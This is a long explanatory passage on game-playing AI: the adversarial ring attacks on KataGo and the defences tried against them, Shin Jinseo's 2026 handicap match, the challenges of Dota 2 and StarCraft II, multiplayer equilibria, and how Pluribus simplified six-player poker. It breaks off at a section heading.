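The first adversary, trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules, which ended the game. Adding a rule against passing too early stopped this completely, so Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary against the repaired program.

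The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then captures the whole group. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. More search reduces its losses but doesn't prevent them. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above the level of the best humans, it lost 97% of its games. At ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72%, though over only 50 games.

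The adversary is a poor Go player that human amateurs beat, but it wins against KataGo by exploiting a specific flaw. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to exploit the same flaw by studying the adversary's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose.

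KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The original adversary stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the new version at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For one, they alternated between training the attacker and training KataGo for nine rounds. For the other, they trained a new program from scratch using a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's type of network.

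| Program under attack | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New trick, no ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

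The defences made attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of its games against the nine-round version won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Defending against a known attack also took little compute. But each defended program remained vulnerable to some version of the ring attack, even though the differences between versions hardly matter to a human player.

Because the vision transformer also lost, the original type of network cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. A program that only ever meets an opponent with its own strength and habits may gain little from exploring unusual positions, and so may settle on a way of judging groups that fails on rings. They have not proved this, and they leave open whether a much deeper network would solve the problem. Either way, self-play did not always find the correct value of a position, even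 though every position has a fixed one. Go should have been a favourable case, since its programs are far stronger than people and an attacker can only place stones or pass.

### The human series win of 2026

Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the AI engine KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul in July 2026. According to 천 (2026), *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, he was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, and he did so with a two-stone handicap. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (5 September 2026) reported that he was the first human to defeat KataGo, but others had already done so with the ring attack.

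In all three games, Shin played Black and had two stones on the board before White's first move, while KataGo received only half a point of komi. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, puts this handicap at about 18 points. The time limits also favoured Shin. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, he had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

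Morse believes that the organisers also turned down the settings that make KataGo more aggressive in handicap games. For those settings, KataGo's developers trained a network with a large search budget against one with a small budget, so that it learned to play risky moves that a weaker opponent might fail to answer. Without them, KataGo plays more as if its opponent were equally strong.

Shin lost the first game after starting a fight in the centre. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) gives his estimated chance of winning at the start of the third game as 99%, with a lead of 18.5 points. That estimate assumes both sides then play about equally well. Morse says professionals with the same handicap win only about 10% of their casual games against FineArt, another leading Go program. Shin gave back just seven points in the third game, which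 Morse considers extraordinary.

He did it by avoiding fights and keeping the position simple. In the second game, he chose a long, complicated opening sequence he had memorised with the help of Go programs. It filled a corner of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse points out that KataGo had no information about its opponent and could not take into account that a human might know the sequence by heart.

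Shin did not need a flaw like the ring to win. His wins suggest that the gap between the best human and KataGo, at these settings, is smaller than many people thought, though three games are too few to measure it. They do not show that he could win on equal terms. Lee Sedol won one game out of five against AlphaGo without a handicap, and Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, lost all three of his in 2017. The sponsors plan to hold the match every year. Morse expects Shin to keep his two stones next time, but KataGo to use its handicap settings and search during his turns.

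## Hidden information, combined actions and long matches

A Go player sees the whole board, places one stone at a time and finishes in about 150 turns. Players of Dota 2 and StarCraft II see only part of the map, often direct many units, and make thousands of decisions in a match. These features would make both games hard to learn even if the other players followed a fixed script.

Dota 2 is played by two teams of five, with each player controlling one character, called a hero. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base. StarCraft II is usually played by two people, who gather resources, build bases and command armies that can grow to hundreds of units. Both games run in real time, without turns. In 2019, OpenAI Five, OpenAI's Dota 2 program, beat the world champions, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, reached the highest league of human players.

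### The size of the two games

The Dota 2 figures come from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), and the StarCraft II figures come from *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019).

| Game | Values per observation | Actions to choose from at each step | Steps per match |
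|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, as DQN played it | 28,224 | 4 to 18 | 900 per minute of play |
| Go | about 6,000 | about 250 | about 150 |
| Dota 2 | about 16,000 | 8,000 to 80,000 for each hero | about 20,000 |
| StarCraft II | up to 512 units with their attributes, plus map layers of 128 × 128 | about 10²⁶ | thousands of actions over tens of thousands of game steps |

The Go figure includes recent positions, which the network receives along with the current board.

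An Atari observation contains more numbers than a Dota 2 observation, but each Atari number is only the brightness of one point on the screen. OpenAI Five received facts about the game, such as a unit's health or the time until a spell is ready, so it did not have to learn to recognise a hero in a picture. Berner and colleagues chose this format because they wanted to study strategy, and because drawing the screen in every training game would have multiplied the computing power the project needed.

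A Go board always has 361 points, but units in Dota 2 and StarCraft II appear and die throughout the match. OpenAI Five's observation has slots for 189 units. The software fills empty slots with zeros, and if there are too many units of one kind, it keeps those closest to the program's own heroes. AlphaStar received a list of units and a map. Seven layers of map data alone contain 114,688 values. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a later StarCraft II program whose input has 600 units with 369 features each and a map with 15 layers, about 467,000 values in all.

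### How actions multiply

If each unit has 25 useful choices, a player with two units has 25 × 25 = 625 possible combinations. With 50 units, there are 25⁵⁰, or about 10⁷⁰.

StarCraft II players can give one order to a whole group of units, which saves time but means they must also choose the group. A player with 50 units can form 2⁵⁰ groups, or about 10¹⁵. AlphaStar could aim an order at any point on a 256 × 256 grid, which brings the number of combinations of group and target to about 7 × 10¹⁹, not counting the different kinds of order.

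The number of possible actions also multiplies when several players act as a team. If each of the five heroes in a Dota 2 team has 10,000 choices, the team has 10,000⁵ = 10²⁰ joint actions. A computer that evaluated a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years for one step of the match. DQN's design, with one network output for each action, is therefore infeasible.

OpenAI Five avoided choosing all five heroes' actions jointly by running five copies of one network with the same weights, each controlling its own hero. The copies had almost the same observations, because teammates in Dota 2 share what they see, and they exchanged part of their processed observations. But each copy sampled its action independently. If the five heroes had two equally good targets and each picked one at random, all five would agree only once in 16 attempts on average. They can agree more often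 if training gives all five copies the same preference.

### Choosing an action in parts

A single player's action also has parts, which in Dota 2 are the type of action, the unit it applies to, a position on the map, and a short delay. Berner and colleagues allowed up to 30 types, 189 units, 81 positions and 4 delays, which multiply to 1,837,080 combinations. A network that gives each part its own set of outputs needs only 30 + 189 + 81 + 4 = 304 outputs.

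*StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the game's interface for learning programs, describes how to choose the parts one after another:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \prod_{l=0}^{L} \pi\left(a^l \mid a^{<l}, o\right)$$

Here o is the observation, aˡ is part l of the action, and a^{<l} stands for the parts already chosen. The program might first choose "attack", then which units should attack, and then a target that suits those units. AlphaStar worked this way, and it picked the units for a group one at a time so that it never had to list all possible groups.

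The first programs in the 2017 paper used a simpler method that chose every part independently:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \prod_{l=0}^{L} \pi\left(a^l \mid o\right)$$

Choosing the parts of an action independently loses the connection between them. Suppose a unit can heal or attack, and both a wounded ally and an enemy are in range. Healing the ally and attacking the enemy are equally good, and the program should do each half of the time so that its opponent cannot predict its choice. If it draws the type and the target independently, each with equal chances, it will heal the enemy a quarter of the time and attack the ally another quarter. A program that draws the type first can then choose a target to match.

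Independent parts would work if the program always healed the ally in this situation. They can still cause trouble during training, when the program tries actions at random, because choosing the ally then looks like a good or terrible decision depending on what another part of the network chose.

Experiments on small tasks have given mixed results on how much this matters. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (Flavin and Sen, 2026) compared 220 combinations of learning method, task and way of splitting the action. Choosing the parts in sequence gave the best results overall but took more time and computation. With PPO, the learning method behind OpenAI Five, separate outputs did better, provided the program also estimated how much each part contributed to the result. Most of the tasks had between 300 and 6,000 possible actions, far fewer than StarCraft II. *Action Space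 Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found no significant benefit from sequential choice on small StarCraft II exercises, but suggests it could help with larger sets of actions.

Landers, Killian and colleagues (2025) tested their method, SAINT, on tasks with up to about 1.35 × 10¹⁸ possible actions. In one of the smaller tasks, a 12-dimensional grid with about 17 million actions, the program moves by setting 24 switches at once. Some combinations cancel out, and others lead into a pit. Independent choice scored −44.1, sequential choice −33.9 and SAINT −13.4, where closer to zero is better. SAINT lets the representations of the parts of the action influence one another before it chooses, but it then draws each part separately, so it would have the same difficulty as independent choice in the healing example. Its advantage must come from how the network calculates the probabilities.

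Choosing the parts of an action one at a time also requires an order, and often there is no natural one, as with the switches in the grid test. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) criticises sequential methods for this and proposes a network that generates the parts without a fixed order.

Even AlphaStar ignored some of the connections between the parts of an action during training. It learned from games that slightly older versions of itself had played, so it gave less weight to actions that the current version was less likely to choose. These reductions multiply across the parts of an action and across successive actions. If three parts each keep 80% of their weight, the whole action keeps 51%, and after ten such actions only about 0.1% is left. Vinyals and colleagues therefore treated the action type, the delay and the remaining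 parts as independent when calculating these weights, although AlphaStar still chose them in sequence when it played.

### When the screen is not enough

Suppose a StarCraft II player has enough resources to defend against either aircraft or ground troops, but not both. A minute ago, the player's scout reached the enemy's base and was destroyed. In one match it saw a fleet of aircraft, and in another it saw tanks. The player's screen now looks the same in both matches, but the right defence is different. A policy that uses only the current screen must choose the same defence in both, or choose at random with the same probabilities.

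The last four frames, which DQN takes as input, would not help here because they cover only a fraction of a second. The player needs to remember what the scout saw or estimate what the enemy now has.

A belief can change even when a scout finds nothing. Suppose the player thinks there is a 30% chance that the enemy has built an airfield, and a scout searches half of the base without finding one. If there is an airfield, the scout had a 50% chance of missing it. The new probability is

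$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 1} \approx 0.18$$

In general, a program can update its belief b after an action a and an observation o as follows:

$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum predicts how the hidden state may have changed, and the first factor gives more weight to states that fit the program's current observation. The calculation requires a probability for everything the enemy might have done since the last observation. It also involves far too many states to track, since ten hidden units that could each be in any of 1,000 places have 10³⁰ possible arrangements. *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (2018) trained a network to make coarser predictions of what the fog in StarCraft hides, on a grid of at most 16 × 16 squares.

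OpenAI Five and AlphaStar used a recurrent network called an LSTM (long short-term memory) instead of calculating explicit beliefs of this kind. An LSTM learns what to keep from earlier steps and what to overwrite. OpenAI Five's memory had 4,096 units for each hero, and training determined what their values represented. The designers also kept giving the network the last observation of any enemy hero that had disappeared from view, and the time since it was last seen.

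Berner and colleagues trained small networks to use this memory to predict things such as the chance of winning and whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular building. In one match against the world champions, the predicted chance of winning fell when the program lost three heroes in quick succession. The memory contained useful information about the course of the match, but the test did not measure how well it tracked enemies in the fog.

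Hidden information also makes training harder because the reason a program is losing may be hidden from it. Vinyals and colleagues gave AlphaStar's value function information about the opponent's side of the game during training. The value function only helped to train the policy and had no role in actual matches, so AlphaStar had no access to this information when it played. In a smaller experiment against fixed opponents, programs trained with the extra information won 82% of their games on average, compared with 22% for programs trained without it.

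Looking ahead also becomes harder. A Go program can copy the board and try out moves, but a StarCraft II program does not have access to the exact state of the game, which it would need to do the same. It can send a unit to scout, but that unit is then unavailable for anything else.

### How many seconds a discount factor covers

OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames per second, so one step lasted 0.133 seconds. A reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its full value. OpenAI reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during one training run, a small change that greatly increases the weight of rewards much later in a match.

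| γ | Time until a reward counts half | Horizon | Value of a reward ten minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 46 seconds | 67 seconds | 0.01% |
| 0.9997 | 5 minutes | 7.4 minutes | 26% |

The half-value time comes from solving γⁿ = 0.5. For γ = 0.998, n is 346 steps, and 346 × 0.133 is 46 seconds. The horizon uses the formula from Berner and colleagues,

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

where T is the length of a step. With the lower value of γ, a decision that pays off ten minutes later has almost no effect on what the program learns. With a γ of 0.99, common in Atari programs, a reward would lose half its value in nine seconds.

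Over the whole project, Berner and colleagues increased the horizon from 1 to 14 minutes. They also took a program trained with a 3-minute horizon and continued its training with longer horizons. Horizons of 6 to 12 minutes made it stronger, though the gains became smaller.

OpenAI Five handled long matches with an existing method and a great deal of training, although many researchers had expected them to require new methods, such as planning separately at several levels. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports that each update traced the workings of the memory back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play. The value function accounted for effects over longer intervals. If the value function has learned that a certain position usually leads to a win, the program can learn from reaching that position without waiting for the match to end.

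Intermediate rewards for gold, kills and damaged buildings also helped OpenAI Five learn. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded only wins and losses and set the horizon to one hour. The program still learned to beat a simple hand-written opponent, but it needed much more training.

AlphaStar used no discount when learning from the final result, which was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It still had to find good plans before it could learn from them. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground troops. If it starts building aircraft, it will play worse at first because it cannot use them, and random experiments are very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps that would make aircraft worthwhile. AlphaStar therefore began by imitating human games and kept using them throughout training.

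### Does a large game have to be a hard one?

None of these counts measures difficulty directly. The survey *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017) listed extremely large decision spaces among the open challenges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning using Capsules in Advanced Game Environments* (2018) called an AI victory in StarCraft II unlikely in the near future because of the game's complexity, but AlphaStar reached the game's top league a year later.

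That 2018 paper also explains the frequently quoted figure of 10¹⁶⁸⁵ StarCraft II states. The calculation assumes 400 units, each able to stand on any square of a 128 × 128 grid. Moving one worker by one square therefore produces a new state, although it will rarely matter to either player. The 2018 paper on predicting hidden units estimates 10⁴⁵ states for each of 100 units in the original StarCraft, which would be 10⁴⁵⁰⁰ in total. (The paper prints 100 to the power of 10⁴⁵, with the base and exponent swapped.) The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 10²⁸⁰⁰ for very similar games, which suggests that neither is a good measure of how hard the games are to play.

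The number of differences that affect good play, which one might call the game's effective size, matters more than its raw size. Several findings suggest that the effective size is much smaller. Of the 1.8 million combinations in OpenAI Five's action space, only 8,000 to 80,000 were available on average, depending on the hero. Only about eight of the 30 action types were available at a typical moment. In StarCraft, a unit can receive thousands of different movement orders, but by the 2018 estimate only about 25 of them have noticeably different effects over the next few frames. Vinyals and colleagues also found that different actions often led to similar or identical behaviour.

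The grid in *SAINT* has more than 200 million states and nearly 17 million actions, but without pits the best policy is to repeat one action until the program reaches the goal. Adding pits leaves the number of actions unchanged but makes the game much harder, because a combination that is good in one place can be fatal in another.

The objection is right about raw size, but the effective size can still be very large. Even with only 25 different choices per unit, 50 units have about 10⁷⁰ combinations. The *SAINT* experiment also shows that the important choices may depend on the situation, so a designer cannot rely on one short list of useful actions throughout the game.

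A count of how often OpenAI Five used each feature of its action space would have made both delayed actions and teleporting look unimportant, although teleporting can decide where the next fight takes place. The designers let the program delay its actions so that it could time them to a single frame, but it never learned to use the option, and acting immediately worked better. At first, the program chose targets for the teleport spell, which moves a hero across the map, with the same outputs it used for all other spells. Teleporting was so rare that the common spells dominated what those outputs learned, so the designers gave it separate ones.

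Letting the network decide what to ignore can lead it to ignore useful actions. Berner and colleagues sometimes added a new action and found that the program quickly learned never to use it. The action helped only in a few circumstances, and the program could not learn which ones once it had stopped trying the action.

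## Why other players make the problem harder to compress

OpenAI Five could ignore most of its possible actions because most of them rarely made a difference. In a multiplayer game, though, what makes a difference depends partly on the other players, and they may change their play once they notice what a program ignores. This leads to a general argument against simplifying such games:

1. A compact description of a game may leave out only what does not affect the best action.
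2. The best action depends on what the other players do.
3. The other players adapt, and they can adapt to whatever the description leaves out.
4. Therefore, no fixed compact description is safe against all players.

There is much truth in this argument, but every step needs a qualification. Otherwise it would be hard to explain how the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, after its designers had sorted billions of different situations into a few hundred groups.

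### Harmless and harmful omissions

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, describe state abstraction as ignoring irrelevant information, so that groups of states become indistinguishable. Poker offers an example. In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and up to five shared cards are dealt to the table later. There are 1,326 possible private pairs, but before any shared cards appear, all that matters about the suits is whether the two cards match. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, therefore reduce the pairs to 169. The rules treat all four suits alike, so no opponent can profit from a program that, at this stage, treats the two and six of spades the same as the two and six of hearts. This fixed description is safe against every opponent, so the argument's conclusion is too broad.

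Symmetries of this kind do not shrink the game enough, because 2.4 billion strategically different situations remain in the last round of betting. Exact abstraction saves nothing when no two situations are exactly alike, as *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) points out. The paper studies approximate abstraction, which also merges situations that are only similar and accepts slightly worse play in return for a smaller game.

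In a one-player game, the harm from treating two different situations as the same depends on how often the program reaches situations where the difference matters. An opponent can make those situations more common by steering the game towards them.

### Playing safe instead of playing best

In rock, paper, scissors, the best move depends on the other player. Paper, for example, is best against someone who always plays rock. But a program that chooses each move at random, with equal probability, breaks even on average against anyone. This is the game's equilibrium strategy, and in every two-player zero-sum game such a strategy has zero exploitability. However, it does not adapt to exploit weak opponents. In rock, paper, scissors it only breaks even against a player who always chooses rock, although in more complicated games weak players still do worse against it because of their own mistakes.

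A "two-player" game here means one with two separate interests. Brown and Sandholm count Dota 2 as a two-player game because the five members of each team want the same result and can communicate freely. A safe strategy can therefore exist in a game with ten people on two teams, but may not exist in a game with three people who each play for themselves.

### How opponents exploit an omission

Many poker programs simplify the game much more crudely than by merging suits. They group similar hands, allow only a few bet sizes, find a near-equilibrium of this smaller game, and translate the result back into real poker. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested four such competition programs at two-player hold'em. Their testing program had access to its opponent's complete strategy and used it after each action to calculate the exact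 probability of every hand the opponent could hold. It then chose the action that looked best one step ahead.

The four programs lost at least 3.3 to 5.1 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. The tester looked just one action ahead, so a perfect opponent would win at least as much.

Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that kept all the cards distinct and simplified only the bets. The program beat the tester by about half a big blind per hand when the tester had to use the same few bet sizes, but lost 2.4 big blinds per hand when the tester could choose from 56. An opponent that knew the strategy could therefore profit from the bets that the designers had left out.

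Two of the tested programs had nevertheless come second and third in the 2016 computer poker championship, where less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three in their matches. Their rivals had no access to their strategies and so did not exploit the huge weaknesses. Slumbot even beat Act1, although Act1 was less exploitable. Other players can adapt to an omission if they have access to the program or enough games to find the flaw, but many have neither.

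### Learning while the others learn

In self-play the opponent also changes during training. For one player, the chance of moving from state s to state s′ after action a combines the rules with the other player's policy:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_{\text{other}}(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

Here b is the other player's action and T gives the probabilities fixed by the rules. If the other player's policy changes, P changes too, even though the rules are the same, which researchers call non-stationarity. Suppose a defender in grid soccer steps left 70% of the time, and an attack on the right succeeds whenever that happens. Once the defender learns to step left only 20% of the time, the same attack from the same position succeeds 20% of the time. A replay memory like DQN's would still be full of examples from the earlier period. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017)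 classifies learning methods by how they cope with this problem, which earlier surveys had not treated explicitly.

Non-stationarity can cause a program to keep changing its strategy without improving. In the simplest form of self-play, each new version trains only to beat the one before it. If the first version always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each new version always beats its predecessor, but the fourth is no better than the first.

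The remedy is to train against the average of all past versions. The table shows a program that starts with rock and then picks the best reply to everything it has played so far, switching moves when two are equally good. The last column gives the exploitability of the resulting mix, counting a win as 1.

| Versions so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
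| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1/6 |
| 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1/12 |
| 300 | 100 | 101 | 99 | 1/300 |

The newest version still plays a single move, and another move beats it. The safe strategy is to average the 300 versions by choosing one at random for each game. Large systems usually approximate this by keeping earlier versions as training opponents, and AlphaStar's league was an elaborate form of this approach.

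### Cycles in real games

Rock, paper, scissors has a cycle of three strategies. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) prove that popular games contain far longer cycles. In their construction, each strategy uses its first moves to signal an identifying number and reads its opponent's number from the opponent's first moves. The two then play to the result that a prearranged table gives for that pair, with one of them losing on purpose if necessary. If each player can send n bits of information before the result is settled, about 2ⁿ strategies can form any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all of them.

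In tic-tac-toe this gives 47 strategies. Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, and ten minutes of StarCraft or Dota allow at least 36,000 bits of information.

No sensible player would use such strategies, which are not meant to win. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Its height represents general strength, which lets a better player beat nearly all weaker ones, and its width represents the variety of styles at a given strength that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest at a fairly low level of skill and narrows towards the best play, where few styles remain that an equally strong player can counter. It also narrows towards the bottom, because few strategies lose to everyone.

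To test this, they created about 1,000 programs for each of several small games, mostly by varying how far a tree search looked ahead, and included some programs that tried to lose. They recorded which programs beat which and sorted them into layers of similar strength. The middle layers were the largest. They then simulated learning with a population of fixed size, repeatedly replacing its oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through strategies without getting stronger. Populations above a critical size, which varied by game, almost always reached the strongest strategies.

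This counts against the pessimistic reading of the argument. If cycles shrink near the top, a strong program has fewer kinds of opponent to prepare for. It also suggests that a good starting point, such as imitating human games, saves work later because training begins above the widest part.

The evidence has limits. Czarnecki and colleagues analysed only two-player zero-sum games, and their Go board was 3 × 3. For StarCraft II, they used strategies from AlphaStar's training, which are not a neutral sample. Blotto, a game devised by theorists, has the opposite shape, and its stronger players must mix more strategies. A superhuman program can still fall outside the narrow part, since KataGo beats strong amateurs, who beat the adversary that beats KataGo.

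### When equilibria stop fitting together

In two-player zero-sum games, each player can pick any equilibrium and play its own part of it, and the two parts will still form an equilibrium. Other games do not guarantee this. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives a minimal example in which two players each choose *a* or *b* and score a point if they match. Both choosing *a* is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing *b*. If one program has learned *a* in self-play and the other has learned *b*, neither scores, even though each plays its part of an equilibrium.

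The difficulty remains in competitive games once there are three players. Brown and Sandholm use the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which everyone picks a point on a ring at the same time and wants to be as far as possible from the others. On a clock face, three players are in equilibrium at 12, 4 and 8, at 2, 6 and 10, or at 1, 5 and 9. If each player chooses from a different set, they can end up at 12, 6 and 5, with two of them side by side.

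Even three-player Kuhn poker, a tiny game with a four-card deck, has this problem. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. In the single round of betting, at most one player can bet another chip, which the others can then match. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, derived a family of equilibria by hand. The table converts their formulas into chips won or lost per 1,000 hands.

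| Strategies | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium in which Player 2 never opens the betting with the two weakest cards | −21 | −21 | +42 |
| Equilibrium in which Player 2 does so a quarter of the time | −31 | −21 | +52 |
| Player 2 and Player 3 follow different equilibria | −21 | −31 | +52 |

In the last row, each of the three players uses a strategy from some equilibrium, but Player 2 loses 50% more than in any equilibrium of the family. A program can therefore compute its equilibrium strategy correctly and still get a worse result than it calculated.

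Equilibrium strategies can still play well without a guarantee. In *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018) chose one of the more robust equilibria from this family and entered it against ten student programs, which used methods ranging from hand-made rules to neural networks. The equilibrium strategy came first without adapting to its opponents, winning about a tenth more than the runner-up. The result covers only one small game and one class of students.

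### Alliances and kingmaking

The first two rows of the poker table also show kingmaking, in which a player who cannot improve their own result decides which of the others does well. Player 2 loses 21 chips either way, but can move about ten chips from Player 1 to Player 3 by betting more often with weak cards, and Player 1 cannot prevent it. *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) reports the same effect in a variant of the game, where one equilibrium lets Player 1 decide how profit is divided between the other two.

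In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but several players may still gain by changing together. In another example from MacQueen and Wright, A can relax or defend, while B and C can each attack A or attack each other. A successful attack takes one point from the victim and gives it to the attacker. If B and C attack each other, their attacks cancel out. It is an equilibrium for them to do this while A relaxes, because if B alone attacked A instead, it would win a point from A and lose one to C. But if B and C both attack A, they win a point each and A loses two, even though A played its equilibrium strategy.

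The members of an alliance also have to keep cooperating. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies a game called Odd One Out, in which three players each choose one of two actions, say heads or tails. A player whose choice differs from the other two wins the whole point. If all three match, they share it. Suppose A always plays heads. B and C could take turns playing tails and win half of the games each, leaving A with nothing. But in any single game, tails is never worse for B than heads, and it is better whenever C plays heads. The same is true for C. When both learn independently, they drift towards always playing tails, which lets A win every game.

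Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games of this simple type and found that in 54% of them one player could put the other two in such a dilemma by sticking to a fixed policy. The figure cannot be applied to large games, but it suggests that the problem is common. In a further experiment, programs that could sign contracts learned to form alliances. Where nobody enforces promises, players have to rely on trust, so a useful description of the game must also include who helped whom and who broke an agreement, which the board does not show.

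### How Pluribus compressed six-player poker

Pluribus succeeded at six-player poker, where players have separate interests and hidden cards, and equilibrium play is not guaranteed to be safe. Brown and Sandholm tried to build a program that would consistently beat strong human players, instead of searching for a theoretically correct strategy.

The researchers first computed a basic strategy for the whole game, which they call the blueprint. To do this, they grouped the possible combinations of private and shared cards.

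| Betting round | Situations after merging equivalent suits | Groups in the blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 169 | 169 |
| 2 | 1,286,792 | 200 |
| 3 | 55,190,538 | 200 |
| 4 | 2,428,287,420 | 200 |

A clustering algorithm grouped poker hands by features that people had chosen. A nine-high straight and a ten-high straight might land in the same group. The designers also limited Pluribus to considering between one and 14 raise sizes, depending on the situation, although the rules allow any whole-dollar amount from $100 to $10,000. Brown and Sandholm picked these sizes manually after seeing which ones earlier versions used.

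The program then learned by self-play, using a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. After each simulated hand, it goes back over one player's decisions and calculates how every alternative would have turned out. For each action a it keeps a running total, the regret R:

$$R(a) \leftarrow R(a) + v(a) - v$$

Here v(a) is the value of the action and v is the average value of the current strategy. The program then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. Suppose it starts by folding, calling and raising equally often, and these are worth $0, $60 and $90. The average is $50, so the regrets are −50, 10 and 40. Next time it calls 20% of the time and raises 80%. Because the regrets accumulate, old opponents continue to influence the strategy, as they do in the rock, paper, scissors table. The average strategy provably approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games,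 but there is no such proof for six players.

Computing the blueprint took eight days on a single 64-core server, which Brown and Sandholm estimate would cost about $144 in cloud computing. During play, Pluribus normally followed the blueprint only in the first round of betting. After that, it searched for a better strategy for the current situation.

Search is harder in games with hidden information than in Go because a position has no fixed value. Brown and Sandholm explain this with a version of rock, paper, scissors in which Player 1 chooses first, in secret. If Player 2 is expected to play the three moves with equal probability, each of Player 1's moves is worth 0, so a search that stops after Player 1's move rates always playing rock as highly as any other strategy. But Player 2 could respond by always playing paper, and rock would then be worth −1.

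Pluribus therefore lets every remaining player choose among four ways of continuing where its search stops. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it that make folding, calling or raising more likely. A one-sided strategy scores poorly in this search because an opponent can choose a continuation that punishes it. Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding before it acts on its actual hand, because if it bet only with the best cards, the other players would fold.

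In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won at least $1 million at poker. After a statistical correction for luck, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or $4.80 at these stakes, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. In a second experiment, two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program and lost an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths. Both results are statistically significant by Brown and Sandholm's one-sided test, though the exact margin is uncertain.

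Pluribus never adapted to its opponents, and Brown and Sandholm made no effort to hide which player it was. The professionals had days to look for weaknesses, and one played more than 9,000 hands, but they did not find enough to beat it. This is good evidence that simplification need not fail when strong players can adapt. It does not rule out a weakness of the kind Lisý and Bowling found, because no opponent in the experiment was trained against Pluribus or given its strategy.

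Pluribus also avoided relying on one fixed description. Brown and Sandholm warn that grouping hands may remove subtle differences that superhuman play requires. In its searches, the program therefore treated the cards of the current round exactly and grouped them only for later rounds, into 500 groups per round. If an opponent's bet size was missing from the search, Pluribus added it and searched again, so it could restore a discarded detail that had become important. The argument does apply to a program that cannot restore such details.

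### Why poker allows it

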